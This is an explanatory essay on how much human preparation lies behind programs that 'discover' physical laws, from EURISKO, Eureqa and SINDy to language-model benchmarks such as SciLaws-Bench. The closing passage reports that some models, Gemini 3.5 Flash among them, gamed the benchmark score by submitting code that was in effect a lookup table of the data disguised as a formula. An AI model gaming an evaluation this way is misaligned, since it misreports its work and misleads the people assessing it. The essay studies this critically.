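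EURISKO has a better claim than AM to have produced something new. Lenat applied it to eight kinds of task, including designing three-dimensional computer chips and fleets for a space-combat game called Traveller. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the fleets won national competitions two years in a row, even though the organizers changed the rules. Facing opponents who wanted to win was a much harder test than rediscovering primes. But Lenat was involved throughout. He ran the program overnight and sometimes removed errors and unpromising heuristics in the morning.

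### How Eureqa looked for conserved quantities

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, used motion tracking to record carts on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another). Their program then searched for conserved quantities, which are combinations of the variables that stay constant as the system moves, such as energy when friction is small.

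The search starts with random formulas made from arithmetic operations, sines, cosines, constants and the measured variables. The program scores them, discards the worst, and makes new ones by changing an operation at random or joining parts of two formulas. In one run on points from an ellipse, thirteen successive changes turned x + x − c − y into y·y + c·x·x, which is constant on an ellipse. Schmidt and Lipson limited formulas to 128 operations, which they estimated still left about 10¹⁰⁸ possibilities. On 32 processor cores, a search took from a few minutes for a single cart to 30 or 40 hours for the double pendulum.

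Each search returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and a person picked the final one. For the double pendulum, accuracy jumped at a certain length, and the formula at that length gave the pendulum's energy. Schmidt and Lipson reported that the program had made its discoveries "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

Their own results show how much the program's output depended on what they supplied. When they gave it only the pendulum's positions, it returned the equation of a circle. It found energy laws when they added speeds, and equations of motion when they added accelerations. When they left sine and cosine out of its building blocks, it returned a polynomial approximation of the pendulum's energy. Given only fast, chaotic motion of the double pendulum, it found conservation of angular momentum, which holds only approximately there. Slow motion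 led to other approximations, and it found the exact energy law only when they combined the two kinds of data. They also cut the double-pendulum search to seven or eight hours by starting it with terms from the laws of simpler systems.

Schmidt and Lipson disclosed all of this curation, but it is hard to reconcile with "without any prior knowledge". They also begin the article by observing that invariants underlie nearly all physical laws, and a program built to look for invariants benefits from that knowledge.

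### A score that every formula gets

A formula can stay constant and still be worthless. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every x, so it contains no information about a pendulum. Schmidt and Lipson therefore required a good formula to predict how one variable changes relative to another.

For two variables, x and y, the data give the slope dx/dy, which is how far x moves for a small step in y. A candidate formula f has its own slope, calculated from its partial derivatives f_x and f_y, which measure how much f changes when one variable moves and the other stays fixed. If f stays constant as the system moves, then f_x·dx + f_y·dy = 0, so dx/dy = −f_y/f_x. This rule excludes sin²x + cos²x because both derivatives are zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. The program averages log(1 + mismatch) over the data, where the mismatch is the difference between the measured and calculated slopes,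 and then negates the average, so the best possible score is 0.

Having more than two variables complicates matters, because other variables change when x does. In the article's supplement, Schmidt and Lipson therefore replace f_x with f_x + f_y·(dy/dx), and f_y with f_y + f_x·(dx/dy), taking both slopes from the data.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, showed that this substitution makes the score useless. Multiplying f_x + f_y·(dy/dx) by dx/dy gives f_x·(dx/dy) + f_y, which is the other expression. The ratio of the two is therefore dx/dy, the measured slope, for every formula f, so every formula scores a perfect 0. Schmidt and Lipson had done this calculation themselves for the energy of the double pendulum and had taken the match as confirmation that the method worked.

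For example, suppose a cart on a spring, which is a harmonic oscillator, has an acceleration of −6x, where x is its position. When x = 1 and its velocity v = 2, the position is changing at a rate of 2 and the velocity at a rate of −6, so the measured slope dx/dv is −1/3.

| Formula | Slope under the published rule | Plain ratio f_v/f_x |
|---|---|---|
| v²/2 + 3x² (the energy) | 0/0 | 1/3 |
| v²/2 − 3x² (the Lagrangian) | −1/3 | −1/3 |
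| v²/2 + x² (wrong coefficient) | −1/3 | 1 |
| x + 2v (arbitrary) | −1/3 | 2 |

Under the published rule, the arbitrary formula matches the data as well as any other. The energy gives zero divided by zero on perfect data, but with any noise it gives the measured slope, as the arbitrary formula does. The plain ratio distinguishes the formulas. It equals the measured slope for the Lagrangian, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and the measured slope with the sign reversed for the energy.

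Hillar and Sommer ran a version of this test on motion-tracking data that Schmidt and Lipson had published. They scored formulas of the form αv² + βxv² + γx² for a range of coefficients. The published rule gave all of them the same score. A rule with plain partial derivatives gave the best score to the formula for the energy, with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 3. Schmidt and Lipson had prescribed the faulty rule only for systems with more than two variables, and an oscillator has two. The test therefore illustrates the flaw but doesn't cast doubt on their result for the single cart.

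### Did the scoring rule contain physics?

Eureqa had found correct laws, so Hillar and Sommer inferred that it had used a different rule from the published one. They thought it had probably used plain partial derivatives for larger systems too, and argued that this rule had physics built in.

For a formula f of position x and velocity v, with partial derivatives f_x and f_v, a perfect score with the sign reversed requires f_v·(dv/dt) + f_x·v = 0. The energy satisfies this because of Hamilton's equations, which describe how positions and momenta change in classical mechanics. Without the reversal, the condition is f_v·(dv/dt) = f_x·v. For the Lagrangian mv²/2 − V(x), where V is the potential energy, this reduces to m·(dv/dt) = −dV/dx, which is Newton's second law for a force that comes from a potential, although Hillar and Sommer leave out the minus sign. They concluded that the score "directly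 incorporates laws of physics" and that the claim of no prior knowledge "appears to be false".

This goes too far for a single cart on a spring. With the sign reversed, the condition means only that f does not change over time. That follows from calculus and would hold for a conserved quantity in any subject. Without the reversal, the position term has the opposite sign, so a person's choice of sign determined whether the program returned a Hamiltonian (the energy) or a Lagrangian. Schmidt and Lipson mention that choice in the supplement. It weakens their claim to have discovered Lagrangians more than it shows that Newton's law was built in.

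In larger systems, the proposed rule does assume some physics. It requires the changes in f due to a position and its velocity to cancel, but f is conserved as long as the changes due to all the variables add up to zero. Hamilton's equations guarantee the stricter condition for a position and its momentum. But Eureqa worked with angular velocities, and in a double pendulum an arm's momentum also depends on how the other arm is moving. The arms pass energy back and forth, so the changes due to one arm's angle and angular velocity do not cancel. Hillar and Sommer's rule would therefore not have given a perfect score to the double pendulum's energy, which Eureqa found.

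Another reading of the supplement avoids both problems. Schmidt and Lipson write that they assume two pairs of interdependent variables in a four-variable system. If they paired each arm's angle with its own angular velocity and then compared the slope between the two angles, a formula would match the data, apart from the sign, if and only if it stayed constant over time. Wrong formulas would score badly, and the rule would contain nothing specific to physics. In their worked example, however, they compare the two variables they have just assumed to be interdependent, which is the case Hillar and Sommer's proof covers. Schmidt and Lipson released a film and fifteen data sets with the article but no program code, so readers could not check which version had run.

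The dispute began within months of publication. Hillar and Sommer (2009) set out a first version of the critique in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal dated the same year. Hillar and Sommer also submitted a technical comment to *Science*, which had published the original article, but the journal eventually rejected the comment. Schmidt and Lipson (2010) repeated the claim that the system had worked without prior knowledge of physics in *Entry for the 2010 "Humies" Awards for Human-Competitive Results*, and did not mention the objection.

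### What the examinations required

Hillar and Sommer found the flaw from the article, its supplement and the published data, without rerunning the search. The proof is one line of algebra, but to reach it they had to work out what Schmidt and Lipson meant by terms such as "symbolic derivative", which the supplement used in nonstandard ways and never clearly defined. They could still only guess which rule had produced the results. A reader without their training in mathematics would probably have accepted the worked example as confirmation.

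Critiques of AM took longer to appear. Ritchie and Hanna's came eight years after the thesis, and Haase's analysis came eleven years after. Haase spent about a year just reimplementing EURISKO. In his thesis, Lenat had told readers where to find AM's code on a Stanford computer, and joked that anyone who wanted to steal AM should "take all four files". He was more protective of EURISKO's code, and in later decades he said he had kept no copy of either program.

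In November 2023, three months after Lenat's death, White_Flame searched for file names listed in the thesis and found both programs in an archive of Stanford's old computer files. A password had protected them while Lenat was alive. In *EURISKO*, seveno4 has since published a version that runs on a revived form of the original programming system, with almost no changes to the code. Anyone can now compare Lenat's files with his published descriptions, but White_Flame warns that the code is dense and often uncommented.

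## Have newer programs needed less human preparation?

People now do less preparation for each law and more for the method as a whole. BACON received two hand-picked columns of data for Kepler's law and a column of sines for Snell's. Later programs can often start from longer tables, and one defines quantities such as mass on its own. But their designers decide in advance which terms a law may contain, which symmetries to look for or impose, or what kinds of object exist. Most of these assumptions are more general than BACON's sines, and researchers have used some of them to find previously unknown results.

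### SINDy and its library of terms

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It looks for equations that describe how a system changes over time. Eureqa bred its formulas by mutation, but SINDy chooses from a fixed list of terms, called a library, that the user writes. It solves the equation

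Ẋ = Θ(X)Ξ

Here X contains the measured variables, with one row for each moment, and Ẋ contains their rates of change. Θ(X) gives the value of every library term at each moment, and Ξ contains the unknown coefficients. The method assumes that most of these coefficients are zero.

*Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) uses the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey as an example, with a library of six terms. Suppose there are x thousand rabbits and y thousand foxes, and the true equations are dx/dt = 2x − xy and dy/dt = xy − y. SINDy should then return these coefficients:

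| Library term | Coefficient in dx/dt | Coefficient in dy/dt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 2 | 0 |
| y | 0 | −1 |
| xy | −1 | 1 |
| x² | 0 | 0 |
| y² | 0 | 0 |

When x = 3 and y = 1, the six terms equal 1, 3, 1, 3, 9 and 1, and the rates of change are 3 and 2. Because one such row can't determine the coefficients, SINDy fits all twelve to hundreds of rows by least squares. It then sets coefficients below a cutoff to zero, refits the rest, and repeats these two steps until the remaining terms stop changing. The user chooses the cutoff, for instance by finding the point beyond which dropping more terms reduces accuracy too much.

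This works very well when the library suits the system. Brunton and his co-authors simulated the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection with chaotic solutions, and gave SINDy every product of the three variables up to the fifth degree. That made 56 candidate terms for each of three equations, or 168 coefficients, seven of which should be nonzero. SINDy found the right seven and estimated their values to within 0.03 percent.

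But if foxes can eat only so many rabbits a day, the true equation may contain a term like xy/(1 + x), which the six-term library cannot express. And if nobody counted the foxes, adding terms in x won't make up for the missing data. *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) says that the user must have measured the right variables and that the library must be rich enough. But a library can also be too long. For one simple linear system, Brunton and colleagues got the right equations with powers up to the second or third, but adding fourth and fifth powers made the answer ambiguous, because combinations of the extra terms could imitate the true ones.

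They nevertheless describe SINDy as working "without assumptions on the form of the governing equations". *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) more accurately notes that the choice of library usually reflects some knowledge of the system. That article extends SINDy to search for suitable variables as well as equations, so the user no longer has to supply the variables but must still supply the library. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) still makes the central assumption that a few terms from a suitable library can describe the system.

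The main example in the 2015 article is the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, which sheds vortices at regular intervals. Experts took about fifteen years to identify the type of transition that starts the shedding, and another fifteen to explain it. It was hard to explain because the oscillation seemed to require cubic terms, while the equations of fluid flow contain only quadratic ones. The explanation, published in 2003, involved a third variable, z, which tracks a shift in the average flow. The variables x and y describe the oscillation, and z quickly settles close to x² + y², so a quadratic term such as xz behaves like a cubic one.

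SINDy recovered equations of this form from a simulation with 292,500 variables, but the researchers first reduced these to three, including the z from the 2003 solution. They also had to include runs that began away from the regular pattern of vortices. Without those runs, SINDy returned cubic terms, the same misleading form that had puzzled the experts. The researchers disclose all this in the article, but the comparison with thirty years of human work is still unfair, because much of that work went into finding the variable that SINDy was given.

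### AI Feynman and a table nobody could collect

In *AI Feynman*, Udrescu and Tegmark (2019) built their program around six properties that physics formulas often have. For example, the variables have units, and the formula may be smooth, contain low powers, or split into parts that share no variables. They tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures and 20 harder ones from other textbooks. It solved all 100 of the Feynman equations, compared with 71 for Eureqa. It also solved 90 percent of the harder ones, up from a previous best of 15 percent. Ibata and colleagues' program later recovered all 120.

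For example, to find the law of gravitation, the program received a table of the force between two bodies and nine other quantities: both masses, the three coordinates of each body, and Newton's constant G. It first combined the quantities into ratios without units, which reduced the nine variables to six.

It then trained a neural network to imitate the unknown formula, so that it could estimate the force at points missing from the table. The program shifted two coordinates by the same amount and found that the network's output didn't change, which meant that only their difference mattered. Two such findings reduced the number of variables to four. In another test, the program found that it could separate the part containing the masses from the part containing the positions, and it solved each part by fitting a polynomial.

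People supplied the list of properties, and the program found which of them applied. The properties suit much of physics, but the data are harder to defend. *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (2023) points out that the benchmark treats constants of nature, including G and the speed of light, as variables. The gravitation table therefore contains many different values of G, which no experimenter could collect because G has only one value.

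In *AI theorist?*, a commentary on the program, Nemenman (2020) notes that Newton had to introduce this constant himself. He adds that the program needed about a million data points to find the law, and that it often failed when the noise was as low as one part in ten thousand, a precision that few experiments reach. Udrescu and Tegmark report an even lower noise limit for gravitation, one part in a hundred thousand. Nemenman also objects that they had to give G its correct units, but he seems to be mistaken, because their results list gravitation among the equations that the program also solved with its unit analysis switched off.

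More broadly, he worries that the program succeeded on textbook equations, where physicists already know that their intuitions hold. Biological data may follow simple rules without having symmetries or low powers, and he sees no obvious replacement for those assumptions. But he suggests that researchers could use failures to decide what to try next. If a program that relies on symmetry can't find a formula, the system may lack that symmetry.

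### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies in the solar system (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained their model on the first thirty years and kept the last three for checking it.

The first stage of their program is a graph network, a neural network that represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For each link it computes a vector that serves as a force, and for each body it stores a number that serves as a mass. It adds up the vectors acting on a body and divides by that body's number, and training adjusts the network and the numbers until the result matches the body's acceleration. In the second stage, the symbolic regression program PySR looks for a formula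 that reproduces the network's forces. Of the more than a hundred million formulas it tried, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation.

The division by mass is Newton's second law, which the researchers wrote into the network. They also wrote in his third law by having the network compute one force for each pair of bodies and apply the exact opposite force to the other body. The network received only the displacements between bodies, so the law could not depend on where the solar system is. The researchers also applied random rotations during training to make the law less likely to depend on direction. They chose spherical coordinates and logarithms to make learning easier, and gave PySR the distance between bodies as a ready-made input.

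The program still had the substantial problem of finding the masses and how the force depends on them and on the distance. The only mass the researchers supplied was the Sun's, which they set to 1 as the unit. The first mass estimates were off by about 9 percent on average, and refitting them with the discovered formula reduced the error to 1.6 percent. The estimates were worst for bodies that barely affect the others, such as Venus, which has no moon. This is expected, because the orbits contain almost no information about those masses.

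Lemos and colleagues list the assumptions in their abstract and acknowledge that the rediscovery "was only possible through the use of inductive biases", meaning built-in preferences for some answers over others. Newton also relied on his laws of motion to reach the law of gravitation, though he had to formulate them first.

They are less careful about the data, which they call real observations. The data, which give the positions of bodies such as Saturn's moons every half hour for thirty years, came from HORIZONS, a NASA service that supplies calculated positions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates these orbits from equations that already include gravity, and adjusts them to match telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. So the program searched for the law of gravitation in numbers partly computed from that law, as BACON.4 did with its table of planets. This probably had little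 effect on the formula, because the calculated orbits closely match the measured ones. But the test is weak evidence of how the method would cope with the gaps and errors in raw observations.

### Good predictions without a law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model without building in the laws of motion. The model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and it was trained on simulated orbits in many different solar systems. Its only task was to predict where the planets would go next, which it did accurately even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

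The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces correctly, but this one got them badly wrong. When the researchers used symbolic regression to find the formula behind its predictions, they got a law of gravitation that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

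In a more general test, Vafa and colleagues fitted the model to many small invented data sets in which the answer depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. They then checked whether it gave related answers for situations where these were similar, as a model using Newton's laws would. The answers were only weakly related. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a collection of shortcuts that each worked for a particular task.

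The built-in laws probably mattered a great deal to the difference between this result and Lemos's, but the two studies are not a controlled comparison. Lemos's network learned from accelerations, while the transformer learned from sequences of positions, and only Lemos's team designed a part of the network to represent force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to Vafa's study, reports that the forces did not appear even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and says the reason is unclear. The safer conclusion is that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a system has found a law, since Kepler could predict orbits without knowing about gravity.

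### What AI-Newton starts with

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) addresses Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's objection to BACON, that people had already chosen the relevant quantities. The program starts without the concepts of mass, force or energy. It builds up concepts and laws as it works through 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. In a typical run of up to 1,200 attempts, it defined about 90 concepts and found about 50 general laws, including Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation.

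The program defines mass by a measurement. In one experiment, a ball hangs from a fixed spring, and the program records how far the spring stretches as a property of the ball. It can also define mass by how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. Physicists call the first quantity gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. The program detected that the two always agree and kept only one.

The program took longer to discover conservation of energy. It first found that kinetic energy stays constant when balls collide elastically, and proposed this as a general law. The law failed in experiments with springs, so the program looked for a simple term that would restore it and found the spring's stored energy. It later added terms for gravity in the same way.

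This goes well beyond BACON, which never had to decide which of many experiments to combine. Fang and colleagues also report that removing some experiments at random did not prevent the important discoveries, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of experiments. But their claim that the program works "without supervision or prior physical knowledge" is hard to accept, for much the same reasons as with Eureqa.

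People have already divided the program's input into balls, springs and planes, and they supply the geometry of these objects and their coordinates in space and time. Its formal language has one category for properties that depend only on an object, which fits mass, and another for universal constants, which fits G. BACON.4 had the first of these categories in the 1970s. The rule for repairing a broken law by adding a term also suits energy, since physicists extended the idea of energy in a similar way.

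The experiments matter at least as much. Fang and colleagues generated the data by solving the equations of Newtonian mechanics and adding random errors. They included spring forces, gravity near the ground, and gravity between celestial bodies, but not friction. Friction affects almost everything in a real laboratory, so mechanical energy is not conserved there, which is one reason its conservation was hard to discover. The two kinds of mass were also certain to agree, because the simulation used a single mass for both.

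Physicists reading a list of 90 concepts can pick out mass and energy because they already know them. In an unfamiliar field, someone would have to work out which concepts deserved attention.

### Results that nobody knew beforehand

These programs have found things people didn't already know, though the evidence varies in strength. Curation therefore doesn't explain all of their results.

The robot scientist Adam is one of the best cases. Biologists knew that certain enzymes were active in yeast but had not traced them to genes, and Adam looked for those genes. It proposed candidates, ran growth experiments to test them, and interpreted the results. Ross King and colleagues, who built it, reported in 2009 that they had confirmed its conclusions with manual experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira accept that Adam produced knowledge no human had supplied, but point out that people had engineered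 its model of yeast, its laboratory tests, its search space and its hardware in advance. Both points are right. The engineers determined that Adam's answers would all take the form "this gene codes for this enzyme". Whether each answer was true still depended on the yeast, and an experiment could have refuted any of them.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's cell-division equation also came from data on living cells, but they checked it by hand using the same data, so the check did not show that the equation holds for other cells.

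In 2020 Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, reported a new formula in cosmology. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, given the halos nearby. They trained a graph network on 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe and used Eureqa to turn parts of the network into a formula:

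δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ is the sum over neighbours j of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, M is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and the Cs are fitted constants. Heavier neighbours contribute more and distant ones less, which makes physical sense. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand.

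The hand-designed formula was not a strong baseline. It has three fitted constants to the new formula's seven, and it only adds up the mass within a fixed radius. In a more convincing test, the researchers removed the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the whole procedure on the rest, and got a formula of the same form. On the excluded halos, its error was 0.089, while the error of the neural network it came from rose to 0.142. A formula that only described quirks of the training data would not have predicted the excluded halos this well. However, Cranmer and colleagues tested it only on simulated halos and left a detailed physical interpretation for later. The result is new and passed a demanding internal test, but that is not independent confirmation.

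The evidence from the oceanographer Laure Zanna's work is similar. According to Quanta Magazine, she rebuilt and modified SINDy's method, then applied it to detailed simulations of ocean currents. The method produced a short equation for the effect of small eddies that coarser models cannot represent. When she put the equation into a coarse model, the flow became much more realistic. This tested the equation in use, but again inside a simulation.

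As early as 1998, Langley's *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* described seven discoveries that researchers had made with the help of programs and published in the scientific literature, including reaction pathways in chemistry and conjectures in graph theory. Langley also described what people had contributed to each one, and he recommended such intervention as the best way to use discovery software. His list is evidence that the programs helped find new results but did not work alone.

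Researchers rarely publish searches that found nothing useful, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each new formula. The published successes show that these programs can find something new, but not how often they do.

### Has the preparation shrunk or moved?

Newer programs have needed less human preparation in some ways. Lemos's team did not have to supply the masses of the planets, and Fang's did not have to supply the concept of energy. Users of AI Feynman don't need to know in advance which symmetries a formula has. Hod Lipson, one of Eureqa's creators, has since worked on the choice of variables. His team trained a neural network to predict the next frames of a video, then reduced the number of variables it could use until its predictions began to fail. This gave an estimate of how many variables are needed to describe a pendulum or a flickering campfire. It did not explain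 what the variables were, and Lipson said of those for the fire, "We don't have names for them."

People now do more of the preparation when they design the program and less when they prepare the data. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo thought that earlier programs relied too much on their creators' taste in formulas, so they downloaded the equations in Wikipedia and had their program favour the operations that appear there most often. This is probably an improvement, because it replaces one designer's preferences with those of generations of scientists, but the program still relies on human knowledge about what laws look like.

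No design can remove this kind of help entirely. Vafa and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average if every possible pattern is equally likely. A method can do well on physics only by favouring the kinds of pattern that physics contains. A program with no preparation would therefore be poor at discovery, so it is more useful to ask whether a program's assumptions suit many problems or only the answer its builders had in mind. BACON.4's sines suited only the intended answer, while a polynomial library or a symmetry test is mostly general. Similarly, Cranmer's team used a graph network both to recover known force laws and to find the dark-matter formula.

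But general assumptions can be harder for an outsider to notice. Anyone who knows Snell's law can see that a column of sines already contains part of it. In Lemos's program, a reader has to recognize Newton's second law in an instruction to divide one number by another, though the researchers pointed it out. SINDy's third variable for the cylinder and AI-Newton's frictionless experiments take more knowledge of the field to spot, even though the published accounts disclose them.

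## Do language models discover laws or remember them?

A language model can produce Kepler's third law without any of the preparation that BACON needed, because the law appears many times in its training text. If someone gives the model a table of planetary distances and periods and asks for a formula, it can answer from the column headings alone that D³/P² is constant, without using any of the numbers. The answer will look the same as one inferred from the data.

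This is recall, and it can help a model at least as much as a hand-picked list of variables helped BACON. The two columns BACON was given narrowed its search, but it still had to find the formula. Training text can supply the variables, the form of the law and the law itself. Training text is also much harder to inspect. Heeffer could compare BACON's refraction table with Ptolemy's because each fits on a page, whereas a large model's training text runs to trillions of words and its developers rarely publish it. Recall is a form of hidden curation when the account of a discovery omits that the answer was in the training text. The people who write the account may not know that it was there.

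Some help from training text is legitimate. A model trained on physics tends to propose the kinds of formula physicists use, much as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program favours operations common in Wikipedia's equations. Human scientists rely on similar background knowledge. A good test therefore has to remove the answer but keep the background knowledge, which is difficult.

### Rewritten equations and missing names

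The 100 Feynman equations that Udrescu and Tegmark used for AI Feynman all come from textbooks, so they are a poor test for a language model. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on these equations and found that its error dropped sharply within the first few guesses. On less familiar equations, the error was higher and fell more gradually, as it would in a real search. Some of the unfamiliar equations were no more complex than the Feynman ones, so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference.

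The researchers then built a benchmark of 239 problems that should be harder to answer from memory. They made 111 by solving a Feynman equation for a different variable. For example, the law of gravitation, which normally gives the force between two masses, might be rewritten to give the distance, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 combine standard terms with invented ones. The rate equation for a chemical reaction might include the familiar term −kA², where A is a concentration, and an invented term such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

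The best system solved 31.5 percent of the rewritten problems, and the best result on the invented ones was 28.1 percent. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the systems ran on Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini came last on every performance measure in a September 2026 comparison of fourteen models.

The benchmark's control test, in which Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the problem descriptions without any data, is more useful today. GPT-4o-mini solved 7 percent of the rewritten problems, even though the researchers had tried to remove those that a model could answer this way. It solved none of the invented problems in chemistry, biology or materials science. Rewriting a law gives limited protection because a model can recall the usual version and rearrange it, but it has no textbook version of an invented term to recall.

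Another approach is to hide what the data are about. Qin and Simon did this with people by leaving the columns of planetary data unlabelled. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with language models by calling the variables x₀, x₁ and so on and leaving out any description of the system being studied. The language model suggests up to three sets of operations, such as sines or powers, but never writes an equation itself. PySR searches for equations that use those operations. LLM-ACES then looks for a starting condition from which the resulting equations make very different predictions, collects new data there, and repeats the process.

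In June 2026 this method recovered the correct form of up to 70.8 percent of the equations in a standard benchmark of systems that change over time, compared with 20.1 percent for SINDy, which had to work with fixed data. The design gives the language model little opportunity to recall a known equation, but it also relies mainly on PySR to find the equation, so the score is weak evidence of what a language model could infer by itself. Removing names also withholds useful information, because a scientist who knows that a column contains temperatures can use that knowledge without already having the answer.

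NewtonBench has 324 tasks in twelve areas of physics, each with a familiar setting but an altered law. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gravitational force proportional to 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². A model that recalls Newton's law will get this wrong. In May 2026, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues) reported that leading models had solved about 30 percent of NewtonBench's complex tasks and that even slight noise halved their performance. Wiemann and colleagues object that the altered laws keep the same general form as the originals. In the gravity example, a model can recall nearly the whole formula and need the data only to correct one exponent.

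### What the models could recall in SciLaws-Bench

The most thorough study so far is SciLaws-Bench, which Huang and colleagues built from 381 research papers and about eight million data points. Its 118 problems cover six disciplines, with topics such as the spread of light in crystals, the strength of earthquakes and the growth of cities. In September 2026 they tested fourteen models on it, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

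Huang and colleagues first measured recall directly. They gave each model the name of the quantity to predict and a list of the input variables with their units, descriptions and typical ranges, but no data. The model then tried five times to write the standard formula. They counted the formula as recalled if at least three attempts had the same structure as the best published one, regardless of the values of the constants.

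All fourteen models recalled the formula in 11 problems, and none did in 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall rate, at 44.1 percent of problems, and GPT-6 had a rate of 33.9 percent. On AI Feynman's textbook equations, GPT-6's rate was 76 percent, so a high score on those equations is weak evidence that a language model can discover laws.

The audit probably underestimates recall. A model may fail to produce an obscure formula from a list of variables but produce it once the data show a familiar curve. It might also offer a better-known formula first, even though it could produce the right one too. Huang and colleagues checked part of the second possibility by accepting any published formula that fitted the data well, which raised the average rate by only about half a percentage point.

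### Familiar laws with an unfamiliar term

Each problem has two versions. In one, the model receives real scientific data and tries to beat the best published formula. In the other, it receives no data at first and has to run experiments on a simulator, whose hidden law is a published formula with a new feature added. If the published formula were Hooke's law, the hidden law might add a small term proportional to the square of the load. A model that returned only Hooke's law would score 50 out of 100, and one that also found the squared term would score 100.

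The table shows results for five of the models. For fit to real data, a score of 50 means a formula predicts held-back data as well as the best published formula, and 75 means it has half the error. Validity is the percentage of scientific requirements the formula meets, such as never predicting a negative mass.

| Model | Formulas recalled without data (%) | Fit to real data | Validity | Recovery of hidden law |
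|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 33.9 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.7 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 |

GPT-6 recalled slightly fewer published formulas than GPT-5.5 but was much better at recovering hidden laws, so greater recall can't explain the improvement. Across all fourteen models, recall helped with the published part of a hidden law, which the models recovered 92 percent of the time when all of them could recall the formula and 61 percent of the time when none could. But they found the complete hidden law only 12 or 13 percent of the time, whether or not they could recall the formula. On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all fourteen models returned the published form and none found the term added to it.

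These results also suggest that language models do more than remember. The 61 percent comes from problems where no model had produced the formula without data, so much of that success must have come from the experiments. GPT-6 found the complete hidden law in 42 percent of all problems and in 39 percent of those where no model could recall the published formula.

The added terms may not be entirely new to the models, though. AI agents proposed them, and a judge selected those that were simple and physically plausible. One term accounts for the energy that earthquake waves lose as they travel through rock, and seismologists already use such a term in other formulas. A model could recall it from elsewhere and use the data to confirm that it belongs. A human seismologist might do the same, so it seems fair to count this as a modest kind of discovery.

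The results on real data are harder to interpret. The models beat the best published formula in 12 percent of the problems where all of them could recall it and 36 percent of those where none could. Recall may have led them to settle for the published formula, but well-known formulas may also be well known because they are hard to improve on. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

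In both versions, people had already chosen the variables and described what each one meant. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter's objection to BACON therefore applies here too, even when no model could have memorized the hidden law.

### Good fits, invalid laws and the choice of an answer

A formula can predict held-back data well and still be scientifically wrong. In one nuclear-physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance, a sharp peak in the response, that does not exist. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of formulas that different models had submitted for the same problem. The better-fitting formula was also the more valid one in only 53.6 percent of 9,279 pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if fit and validity were unrelated.

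Ties in validity counted as half an agreement, which pulls the figure towards 50 percent, so fit is probably a somewhat better guide when two formulas differ in validity. When one formula fitted much better than the other, agreement rose to 66.4 percent, which is still too low to justify trusting a formula on its fit alone. The validity checks come from existing papers, so they could penalize a correct law that overturned an accepted requirement.

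Some models also gamed the score by submitting code that looked like a formula but in effect stored the data in a lookup table or long lists of fitted numbers. Gemini 3.5 Flash failed the check for this in 9.3 percent of problems, compared with 0.8 percent for GPT-6. Without that check, anyone reading only the scores would have mistaken these submissions for good laws.

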